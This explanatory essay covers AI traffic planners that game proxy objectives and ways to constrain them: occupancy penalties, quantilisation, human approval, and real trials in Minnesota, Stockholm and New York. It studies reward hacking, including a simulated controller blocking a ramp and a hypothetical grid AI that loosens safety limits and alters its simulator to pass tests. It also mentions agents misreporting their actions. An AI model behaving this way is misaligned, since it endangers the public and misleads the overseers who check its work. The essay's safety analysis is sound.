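In ordinary traffic, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes, so average speed works as an objective. Drivers almost never stop on a motorway entrance ramp and stay there, so an engineer who chooses this objective has little reason to check how it would perform if one did. In Pan and colleagues' simulation, the larger networks parked a car on the ramp, and average speed stopped being a good measure of commute times.

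An impact penalty discourages this by counting the parked car's effects on everything else. Engineers can instead penalise the controller for behaving in ways that nobody has tried. They compare its behaviour with a *base policy*, which is the established way of operating. They use this comparison because they have evidence that the proxy works in the situations the base policy produces, but little or none that it works in others.

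### A proxy that works in ordinary traffic

Laidlaw and colleagues formalise this idea by calling an objective a correlated proxy if it has a positive correlation, r, with the true goal across the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a system optimised for such a proxy does worse on the true goal than the base policy did. Under this definition, an objective that is the reverse of what people want is not a proxy, and a mediocre result is not reward hacking if it still beats the base policy.

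They tested the definition on the merging task with the parked car. Their base policy was a network trained to imitate a standard model of human driving, and under it higher average speed correlated with shorter commutes. Pan and colleagues had found the opposite correlation in this task, but they measured it on the controllers they were training.

The definition allows a proxy to be wrong by any amount in situations that the base policy rarely produces. Suppose accidental power failures affect one peak hour in 10,000 in the invented city. Delay is very low in those hours and residents are miserable, but the hours are too rare to change the correlation much. An engineer who checked the city's records would conclude that low delay is an excellent proxy for what residents want.

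### Measuring how far a planner has strayed

An *occupancy measure* records how often each combination of situation and action occurs under a policy:

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) × E[Σ γᵗ × 1(sₜ = s and aₜ = a)]

The last factor is 1 whenever the system is in situation s and takes action a, and 0 otherwise. As before, γ reduces the weight of later moments, and the factor 1 − γ makes the frequencies add up to 1. A signal controller's occupancy measure might show that the controller spends 3% of its time giving green to an empty road.

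A policy's score is found by multiplying how often it takes each action in each state by the reward for that combination, then adding up the results. Two policies with the same frequencies, known as the occupancy measure, therefore get the same score on every objective of this kind, including the true goal that nobody has managed to write down. A small change in the frequencies can do only limited harm.

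Laidlaw and colleagues measure the change with the chi-squared divergence:

χ² = Σ (μ_new − μ_base)² / μ_base

The division by μ_base makes it expensive to do something often that used to be rare. They prove that:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √χ²)

Both gains are measured relative to the base policy, in standard deviations of the relevant score under that policy. If the expression in brackets is positive, the true result must have improved. The theorem applies only if every combination of situation and action that the new policy produces also occurs under the base policy.

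The planner therefore maximises its proxy score minus a penalty, λ√χ². The theorem gives the weight λ as σ√(1 − r²), where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy score under the base policy, so a better proxy needs a smaller penalty.

Suppose engineers in the invented city have already used the retimed signals in half of past peak hours. Average delay in the records is then 1,461 vehicle-hours. Assume a standard deviation of 140 and a correlation of 0.95 between low delay and what residents want. The table shows what happens if the planner uses each plan every day. All numbers are illustrative.

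| Plan | Past peak hours with these conditions | Fall in delay (standard deviations) | Penalty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal retiming | 1 in 2 | 0.41 | 0.31 | +0.10 |
| Power cut | 1 in 10,000 | 10.1 | 31.2 | −21.1 |
| Cordon charge | None | 2.9 | Infinite | Not allowed |

The planner chooses retiming, and the theorem guarantees a real improvement of at least 0.11 standard deviations. The power cut has by far the largest effect on delay, but its penalty is three times that effect, even though no rule covers electricity.

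The guarantee is conservative. If the correlation were 0.9 instead of 0.95, the penalty for retiming would rise to 0.44 and the theorem would no longer guarantee an improvement, even though retiming would very probably still help.

### The ramp stays open

A realistic simulation has too many situations to count, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained a second network to distinguish the controller's behaviour from the base policy's. They used its output to estimate how much more common each situation was under the controller than under the base policy. The controller lost points for situations that the second network could easily attribute to it.

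The table shows scores, in thousands, on the true goal of short commutes. Each score is the median of five runs, and scores closer to zero are better.

| Controller | True score (thousands) |
|---|---|
| Rewarded for average speed, no penalty | −57.38 |
| Base policy | −2.28 |
| Rewarded for average speed, penalty on action probabilities | −1.29 |
| Rewarded for average speed, penalty on occupancy | −1.15 |
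| Rewarded for short commutes | −0.93 |

The controller had the same faulty objective with and without the occupancy penalty. Without the penalty, it blocked the ramp and did about 25 times worse than the base policy. With it, the controller achieved 84% of the improvement it could have made with a reward for the true goal.

The researchers reported the best of several weights, chosen using the true score, which a city wouldn't have. But their full results suggest that setting the weight to σ is a safe choice, which is enough for any correlated proxy because √(1 − r²) can't exceed 1. At that weight the controller scored −1.85, still better than the base policy. The best result came at a fifth of that weight. At a tenth, the median was still good, but the five runs varied so much that some must have gone badly, and at a twentieth the score fell to about −54. An engineer who started at σ and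 lowered the weight to improve traffic would have had little warning before the ramp closed.

The details of the penalty also matter. When it counted only situations, not actions, the best score was −2.18, hardly better than the base policy. These results all come from one simulated merge, where the base policy was a reasonable way to drive and the controller started as a copy of it.

### Small changes that add up

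A simpler penalty compares only the probabilities of actions in each situation, not where those actions lead. Chatbot developers already use a version of it when they train a model to produce answers that people rate highly. They penalise the model for answers that the original model would have been unlikely to give.

This can fail when a system makes many decisions in a row. Suppose a city's usual controller has a 0.1% chance of closing a ramp in each minute of a two-hour peak, and a closed ramp stays closed for the evening. The ramp then closes on about 11% of evenings. A new controller with a 2% chance per minute acts the same way as the old one in about 98% of minutes, but it closes the ramp on 91% of evenings. A penalty on action probabilities would reflect only the small difference in each minute, whereas an occupancy penalty would reflect that the ramp was now usually closed.

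Something similar happened in a simulation of a patient with diabetes, where the proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A controller could give slightly less insulin at each step, staying close to the usual actions, until the patient's blood sugar was far outside the healthy range. None of the penalties on action probabilities improved on the base policy's score of about −73, while the occupancy penalty reached −48. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that for almost any penalty on action probabilities, there are environments where it can't guarantee an improvement.

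But in the merging task, the simpler penalty did nearly as well. The two penalties are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single answer, but the researchers expect them to differ for agents that hold long conversations or use tools, which would include TrafficClaw.

### Choosing at random from the better usual plans

*Quantilisation* limits unusual behaviour without a penalty. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, proposed it in a paper that the institute summarised in *New paper* (2015). The planner starts with a distribution of usual plans, weighted by how likely people are to propose them. It ranks these plans by expected score, then picks at random from the top fraction q.

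A city could draw 100 plans in proportion to how often its engineers propose them, score them all, and pick one of the best ten at random, which makes q 0.1. Suppose one in a million of the engineers' usual proposals is a power cut, and that it would score best. The chance that the 100 plans include one is about 1 in 10,000. The planner would then pick it only one time in ten, for an overall chance of about 1 in 100,000. A planner that searched every possible plan for the best score would choose the power cut every time.

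In general, the expected harm from quantilisation is at most 1/q times the expected harm from picking a usual plan at random. Quantilisation makes no plan more than 1/q times as likely as it was, so this limit applies even to harms that nobody has thought of. According to MIRI, it is also the best strategy among those that keep harm within the limit.

Lowering q soon stops being worthwhile. If usual plans cut delay by 0 to 10%, with every figure equally likely, a random plan cuts it by 5% on average. Picking from the top tenth raises the average to 9.5%, and from the top hundredth to 9.95%. The second step gains less than half a percentage point but raises the possible harm from ten to a hundred times the usual level.

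*Quantilisation* does little about harms that are already common. If one usual plan in 50 leaves slow walkers stranded in the road and those plans score well, a planner with q at 0.1 could choose such a plan one time in five. According to *When to use quantilization*, the method relies on the people who write the objective to account for mistakes they often make themselves, though they may forget some other possible failures. Transport planners don't always meet this condition, as California's long reliance on driver delay in its environmental reviews shows.

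Another weakness, which MIRI acknowledges, is that the risk adds up over repeated decisions. If each plan has a 1 in 100,000 chance of ordering a power cut, a planner that picks one plan a day has about a 4% chance of ordering one within ten years. A planner that picks a new plan every five minutes will order about one a year. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions and gives a reasonably fast algorithm, but it assumes the harm from each decision is independent of the others. This may be wrong for blackouts, since a second night without power is usually worse than the first.

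Choosing at random also lowers the measured score. According to *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), the loss may be large, but the agent may often do better on the true goal when the score is unreliable.

### A theorem about very capable planners

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that writing a good enough objective for a sufficiently capable AI is practically impossible. If engineers could write one, they wouldn't need to restrict the planner.

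They consider an AI that knows how its environment works and finds the policy with the highest expected score. The designer fixes the objective in advance, and it scores only outcomes. The main theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent of each other and of which outcomes the AI can bring about.

Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparing two kinds of ignorance. A robot that moves its joints at random falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that pursues a randomly chosen goal might rearrange the world into something nobody could live in. They set a safety threshold between these two levels of performance and call anything below it catastrophic. To stay above the threshold, the designer must convey at least this much information about what people want:

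information ≥ (1/p) × D

Here p is the chance that a capable AI could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face. The outcome is the one for which this average is highest. D measures how hard it is to single out an acceptable outcome. Formally, it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The two distributions here are coin flips. One coin lands heads with a probability equal to the safety threshold, and the other with a probability roughly equal to the value achieved by pursuing a random goal. The designer has to describe many acceptable outcomes because most will turn out to be impossible, so p multiplies the burden.

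Marklund and colleagues give an example similar to the power cut. An AI maintains the software for an electricity grid, and its objective rewards few outages and good results in simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The AI loosens the limits to reduce shutdowns, then alters the simulator so that the software still passes. This reduces outages but raises the risk of a catastrophic blackout. The utility could correct the objective after noticing this, but they argue that there are too many possible failures to rule out in advance.

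The amount of information the theorem requires depends heavily on the numbers assumed. The paper suggests that describing a single outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer might need millions or billions of descriptions. But if the safety threshold is 0.5, a random goal achieves 0.001, and p is one in a million, then D is about 4 bits and the minimum is 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. Any city could supply that much. If a random goal achieved only one billionth, D would still be just 14 bits. The theorem becomes alarming only when acceptable outcomes are extraordinarily rare among those the AI could bring about.

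That is implausible for a planner that controls only traffic lights, though it might be true of an AI able to reshape a whole society. Even with a random goal, a traffic-light planner would leave the city mostly working, so D would be close to zero. The assumption that outcomes are unrelated is also unrealistic. A planner that learns how residents feel about a blackout in the north of the city also learns a lot about how they would feel about one in the south. In a second theorem, the AI can generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not between groups. The researchers argue that this is unlikely to reduce the burden enough, and leave other kinds of generalisation to later work.

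Their third, more hopeful result concerns an AI that maximises λ times its proxy score minus a penalty for moving away from a set of simple, uninformed policies. Here a higher λ means more pressure to optimise, the reverse of its role in the occupancy penalty. However little information the designer can convey, some proxy and some level of pressure will make the AI do better than the uninformed policies alone. They call this Goldilocks' Law. The earlier example of smooth traffic and access to the city followed the same pattern, with the total rising before it fell.

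The result supports holding a planner back, but it is of little practical help to an engineer. It shows that a suitable proxy exists, but not that delay is one. It also doesn't specify how much pressure to apply, and the gain could be tiny. The merging experiment is better evidence that the approach can work with an ordinary proxy, though it used a far less capable system.

### What a city gives up

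All these methods depend on a good record of past operation. Cities have plenty of data on ordinary weekdays but very little on floods, evacuations or sudden bridge closures. In an emergency, the best response may be one that nobody has used before, and a planner held close to ordinary operation would be slow to find it. The record also has to include the conditions that matter. If the city's detectors never register pedestrians, the planner could make pedestrians wait much longer without appearing to depart from normal operation.

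A planner that stays close to past practice also preserves the injustices in it. An optimiser kept close to Boston's old school timetable would have avoided the upheaval of 2017 but kept most of richer neighbourhoods' advantage. The theorem by Laidlaw and colleagues guarantees at best an improvement on the base policy, and a small improvement on an unfair system can leave it unfair. The guarantee covers only the overall score, so some neighbourhoods could still end up worse off.

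These methods treat a city's first cordon charge at least as harshly as a plan to cut the power every evening. In the example above, the power cut received a finite penalty because accidental blackouts had happened before, while the charge received an infinite one. Attainable utility preservation handles this case better because it measures how a plan affects people's ability to get around, whether or not anyone has tried it before.

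The city could add records of another city's cordon charge to its own, but low delay might be a better or worse proxy there. It could also introduce its own charge, which would give the planner local data.

Updating the record automatically would defeat the purpose, as it would with the baseline of an impact penalty. Suppose a quantilising planner with q set to 0.1 replaces its record of usual plans with its own choices at the end of each month, and makes enough choices for rare plans to appear. Plans that cause power cuts start as one in a million of the usual plans. They make up one choice in 100,000 in the first month and one in 10,000 in the second. By the sixth month, every plan the planner chooses causes a power cut, although the risk in each month was no more than ten times the risk in the record used that month.

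## Human approval, trials and the ability to reverse

A city council that reads a planner's proposals will almost certainly reject a daily blackout, even if no rule forbids it. Human approval can stop harms that engineers left out of the objective, but only if the reviewers learn about them. Suppose staff in the invented city receive a form that gives only each plan's number and predicted delay: 1,403 vehicle-hours for plan 1, 1,057 for plan 2 and 47 for plan 3. They will approve plan 3, the power cut, because it has the lowest predicted delay, which is also why the planner ranked it first.

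A busy official might approve the power cut if the form described it only as "evening demand reduction, 97% less delay". That summary would be accurate, although a real form would give more detail. Boston's school committee voted unanimously for a change to school hours that parents rejected as soon as they saw the new hours for their own school.

### What a proposal should disclose

A proposal should state how many trips the plan removes and who makes them. The cordon charge in the invented city removes 420 trips an hour. Before voting on it, a council needs to know how many of those drivers would take the bus, how many would travel at another time, and how many would miss a shift or a hospital appointment.

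It should also list what the planner's model covers, so that a reviewer can compare the list with the plan. If the plan acts on the electricity grid but the model covers only roads, the reviewer can reject the plan without a forecast of the harm.

Reviewers also need to see the rejected alternatives to judge how much less a milder plan would achieve. In the invented city, the charge achieves about 31% of the power cut's reduction in delay without cutting off anyone's electricity.

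Finally, the proposal should state who can stop the plan, how long the city would take to return to normal afterwards, which effects would remain, and what measurement would trigger a reversal. Staff should check these answers with a separate simulator, since an agent that misreports its actions could also misreport its plans.

Even a complete proposal won't reveal a harm that neither the planner nor the reviewer has thought of. Reviewers also get tired. If a planner submits 400 changes a day and nearly all are harmless, staff will soon approve them without reading them, so a city has to reserve their attention for the plans that need it.

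### Approval that depends on the size of the change

The table shows how the invented city might divide decisions between the planner and people. The bounds are illustrative.

| Plan | Who decides | How the city can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Signal retiming | The planner, if it moves at most 5 seconds of green per cycle and makes nobody wait over 90 seconds | Restore the stored timings within minutes |
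| Cordon charge | The council, after publishing the proposal and hearing objections | Stop charging on a date fixed in advance, unless the council votes to continue |
| Power cut | Nobody, because it lies outside the planner's remit and the planner has no connection to the grid | Restore the power within minutes, though some of the harm may be permanent |

Engineers should measure the 5-second limit from the last timings they approved. If the limit applied to each day's change, the planner could remove a side street's entire 30 seconds of green in six days without approval. Engineers should also check the total effect across the city, because many small delays can add up.

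Reviewers can decide which plans need more scrutiny by asking how many people would lose access, how quickly harm could occur and how hard it would be to undo. These criteria are better than predicted delay, because closing one motorway ramp might hardly change the city's total delay but could cut a neighbourhood off from its hospital.

### Minnesota switches off its ramp meters

In 2000, Minnesota's transport department ran about 430 ramp meters around Minneapolis and St Paul. The department judged them by the flow and speed of freeway traffic and strongly resisted outside analysis, according to Streets.mn's *Ramp Meter at I-35W* (2014). The department had commissioned three university studies to try to avoid a shutdown, but these used simulations and existing data. The state legislature then required it to switch the meters off and measure what happened.

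The ramp meters stayed off from 16 October to 8 December. Cambridge Systematics' *Twin Cities Ramp Meter Evaluation* (2001) compared five weeks of data with the meters on and five weeks with them off, mainly on four freeway corridors.

| Measure at peak times | Change with the meters off |
|---|---|
| Freeway travel time | 22% longer, or 2.5 minutes on a stretch of about nine miles |
| Average wait at a metered ramp | 2.3 minutes shorter |
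| Unpredictability of freeway travel time | 91% greater |
| Traffic carried by the freeway | 14% less |
| Crashes | 26% more, after adjustment for the season |

For a driver who used a metered ramp and drove nine miles, the slower drive and the shorter wait almost cancelled out. But only 54% of peak-time travellers on these corridors regularly met a working meter, and the rest had a slower freeway without a shorter wait. People with long commutes also lost more than people with short ones. Zhang and Levinson's *Travel Time Variability After A Shock* likewise found that the meters were particularly helpful for long trips.

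The consultants estimated that metering was worth about $40 million a year. Only $247,000 of this came from shorter average travel times. Fewer unexpected delays accounted for $25.4 million and fewer crashes for $18.2 million, while extra fuel use reduced the total by $8 million. An official who saw only the effect on average travel time would have had good reason to scrap the meters, which cost $2.6 million a year to provide and run.

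The study also didn't establish where the missing freeway traffic went. Traffic on the freeways fell by 9% with the meters off, but it didn't rise significantly on the parallel main roads that the team monitored. The consultants thought the cars had most likely moved to other times of day or to unmonitored local streets.

The shutdown showed that the meters worked, but the department still shortened their hours afterwards and made them change from red to green more quickly. Among commuters on the test corridors, support for modifying the system had risen from about 60% to 70%, and support for restoring it unchanged had fallen from about 20% to 10%. Cambridge Systematics had recommended balancing traffic flow against safety and the length of queue the public would accept.

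According to the U.S. Department of Transportation, freeway speeds fell by 5 to 10% between 2000 and 2001. Its *Mn/DOT Ramp Meter Evaluation* (2002) reports that support for a complete shutdown of the ramp meters fell from 21% to about 14% over the same period. Commuters seem to have preferred somewhat slower freeways with shorter waits, although growing traffic may explain part of the fall in speed. An optimiser that counted only freeway speed would have scored the new meter settings as worse than the old ones.

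The test itself did some harm that switching the meters back on couldn't undo. While the meters were off, the metered freeways had 476 peak-time crashes, 99 more than the consultants would have expected for that time of year. The study also cost $651,600.

### Stockholm's trial and vote

Stockholm ran a trial of a congestion charge from 3 January to 31 July 2006. Drivers paid 10 to 20 kronor, depending on the time of day, each time they crossed a cordon around the inner city. The number of vehicles crossing fell by roughly a fifth. Traffic rose again once the charge stopped, which is good evidence that the charge had caused most of the fall.

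Before the trial, most residents opposed the charge. They lived with it for seven months and then without it for several weeks, and in a referendum that September a narrow majority of the city's voters supported it. The charge returned permanently in August 2007.

Because the trial had a fixed end date, residents could compare conditions with and without the charge, and the charge would lapse unless politicians brought it back. But the result of the vote depended on whom the city asked. Several surrounding municipalities held their own referendums, and most voters there opposed the charge. Many of them would pay it without enjoying the quieter streets inside the cordon.

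### New York's toll since January 2025

New York has charged most cars $9 to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street at peak times since 5 January 2025. The Metropolitan Transportation Authority, which runs the toll, reported that 11% fewer vehicles entered the area than it would have expected without the toll. According to its *Congestion Relief Zone Tolling First Evaluation Report* (2026), average speeds there rose by 4.6% in the first ten months. Morning speeds rose by 23% on the bridges and tunnels leading into the area.

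Traffic has not risen again. SparkyData's *Twenty months of the toll* (2026) finds that weekday entries from March to mid-September 2026 were 3.4% lower than in the same period of 2025. This comparison is more reliable than the MTA's 11% figure because both years' counts come from the same cameras, whereas the MTA had to estimate what traffic would have been without a toll. Entries by cars, pickups and vans fell by 7%, while entries by taxis and app-based cars rose by 2%.

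The toll's effect on traffic speed is harder to judge. The city's indicator based on yellow taxis has dropped to 6.5 mph, the lowest in its open records, but Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues (2025), in *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing*, estimate that the toll raised speeds in the zone by 11%. Both can be right, because the taxi figure tracks one fleet over time, while Cook and colleagues estimate what speeds would have been without the toll. Their estimate is better evidence of whether the toll works. A planner that relied on the taxi indicator might rate the toll a failure and raise it.

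Cook and colleagues also found that speeds rose outside the zone, especially on roads that drivers use to reach it. The gain per trip was small, but there are so many of these trips that they account for most of the total benefit to drivers. Chikish, Colman and colleagues (2026), in *Congestion Pricing and EMS Response Time*, found that ambulances responded faster under the toll, with little sign that delays had moved to neighbouring areas. They argue that cost-benefit studies undervalue such tolls by leaving out faster ambulance response.

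The hoped-for improvement in air quality hasn't appeared. Mass Transit's *NYC Health Department releases Congestion Relief Zone air quality study results* reports that the city's Health Department compared pollution before and after the toll, using a control site that the toll didn't affect, and found no change due to the toll. The department also found no added pollution in the poorer neighbourhoods along major highways, where residents had feared diverted traffic. *After 1 year, congestion pricing in Manhattan did not significantly improve air* (Spangler, 2026) notes that almost none of the measured changes were statistically significant.

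The most useful lesson for an AI planner from New York's toll may be how the agencies behind it prepared for side effects. Before the toll began, they named specific places where it might cause harm, set thresholds for action and chose remedies. They modelled 102 junctions and agreed to monitor four. If a junction was badly congested and its average delay rose by at least five seconds, the city would intervene.

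One junction, at East 36th Street and Second Avenue, met the threshold. Average delay there rose by 22 seconds in the morning peak and 29 seconds at midday. In August 2025 the city moved three seconds of green time from the avenue to the cross street. According to the city's model, this would remove a little over half of the added delay.

The original assessment had identified this junction as a risk, but an updated forecast in 2024 predicted trouble only at East 125th Street. Delay there rose by eight seconds at midday, but that junction never became congested enough to require action. The update assumed a later $15 toll, so it wasn't a direct forecast of the first year. Still, if the agencies had monitored only East 125th Street, they would have missed the one junction that required action.

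Thresholds for action can overlook side effects, just as objectives can. On the FDR Drive, a highway along Manhattan's east side, northbound traffic in the busiest evening hour was 12% higher in March 2025 than before the toll. The agencies had promised to act only if traffic rose by more than 5% and delay rose by at least 2.5 minutes. Delay rose by nine seconds, so they did nothing further. Nearby residents might care more about the extra cars than about the delay. The agencies did monitor the air there separately.

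This review took a long time. New York State authorised the toll in 2019, and the governor paused it for several months in 2024, according to amNewYork. 6sqft's *One year of congestion pricing in NYC, 27 million fewer vehicles* reports that opponents have brought nearly a dozen lawsuits. At first-year revenue of about $550 million, each month of delay cost the MTA about $46 million and kept drivers and ambulances on slower roads.

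But the review also improved the plan. Modelling for the environmental assessment predicted that some drivers would avoid the toll by going up the FDR Drive, turning round at East Houston Street and coming back down, so the MTA decided to charge for that manoeuvre. The final scheme also has lower overnight tolls to discourage lorries from diverting through other neighbourhoods, and a discount for frequent drivers on low incomes. A planner that minimised only delay in Manhattan would have had no reason to add the discount.

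### What a trial can miss

Some effects take longer to appear than a trial lasts. Minnesota's meters favoured long commutes, so over many years they might encourage people to live further from work, but an eight-week shutdown is too short for people to move house in response. Shops may take several years to close or relocate after a cordon charge begins, and New York's toll has run for less than two years, which is too short to show such effects.

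People also behave differently when they know that a policy will end. A six-month trial of Mexico City's driving ban would probably have made the ban look more effective than it turned out to be, because few families would have bought a second car to get round a temporary restriction.

A policy can also become harder to reverse the longer it lasts. New York could switch off its toll cameras in a day, but the MTA reports that the toll has made $15 billion available for transit projects. If the toll were cancelled, the agency would have to find that money elsewhere. A proposal should therefore include an estimate of how the cost of stopping will grow, and a council should schedule its decision on whether to continue before large contracts depend on the policy.

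Trials are unsuitable for plans that could cause irreversible harm. If the invented city cut power for one evening as a trial, it could restore the power afterwards, but a patient whose ventilator had failed might already be dead. Starting with a small district would put fewer people at risk but would not make the harm acceptable. For such plans, the city has to rely on denying the planner access to the controls.

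### European and American rules

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, classifies an AI system as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in managing road traffic or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. As adopted, the Act defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function, or whose failure or malfunction endangers people or property. Software that prevents conflicting green lights would seem to qualify, but a planner that only recommends cordon charges probably wouldn't.

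A signal optimiser is a less certain case, depending largely on what counts as a malfunction. If it leaves slow walkers stranded in the road because its objective ignores them, it is working as designed. A regulator could reasonably call that a dangerous failure, but the wording fits a broken sensor more easily than a faulty objective.

The EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against trusting it too readily, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Oversight must suit the system's risk and autonomy. The Act doesn't require a person to approve every decision, which would be impossible for traffic lights.

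It also requires public bodies to assess the effects on fundamental rights before using most kinds of high-risk system, but exempts the infrastructure category. A city could therefore comply without working out which residents would lose their trips.

These requirements were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them, according to the National Law Review. They will now apply to traffic and utility systems from 2 December 2027, and to high-risk AI built into products covered by other EU safety laws from 2 August 2028.

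The United States has no comparable federal law for AI in infrastructure. In December 2025 its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), with partner agencies in the US and six other countries, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the systems that control physical equipment, such as signal controllers and electrical substations.

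The guidance advises operators to check whether AI suits a task before connecting it, keep people responsible for safety, and make sure equipment can fall back to a safe state if the AI fails. It warns against relying on language models for safety decisions. The advice is sensible but voluntary, and it deals mainly with security and reliability. An operator could follow all of it and still give the planner an objective that counts only delay.

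### Decisions too fast for people

The best argument for autonomy is that traffic changes faster than people can review decisions. A hypothetical city with 1,000 junctions on 90-second cycles would need 40,000 signal timing decisions an hour. At ten seconds per decision, checking them would take 111 people working without a break, and the queue might clear before somebody approved a longer green light.

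People can instead approve the rule that produces these decisions. Minnesota began automating its ramp meters this way in March 2002. The U.S. Department of Transportation describes a system that collected detector data every 30 seconds and adjusted each meter to freeway conditions and the length of the ramp queue. After the shutdown, the state had decided how to balance freeway speed against waiting on the ramps, and the software could apply that kind of balance all day.

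Human review can also be too slow for small timing changes. Engineers counted the traffic at East 36th Street in May 2025, but the city did not move the three seconds of green until August. An adaptive controller could have made the same adjustment within a day. If the controller kept to its minimum green and crossing times, requiring a person to approve such a change would prolong a known harm while adding little protection against unforeseen effects.

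This argument doesn't apply to a cordon charge, because a decision that takes effect over months never has to be made in seconds. New York's delays were expensive, but a planner with the power to impose a good charge could impose a bad one just as quickly.

Emergencies are harder, because a large intervention, such as closing a road after a crash, may be needed within minutes. Engineers can approve a set of responses in advance, with the conditions for each. The planner could then close a ramp at once when detectors and cameras confirm a crash, but the closure would lapse after, say, 30 minutes unless someone in the control centre renewed it.
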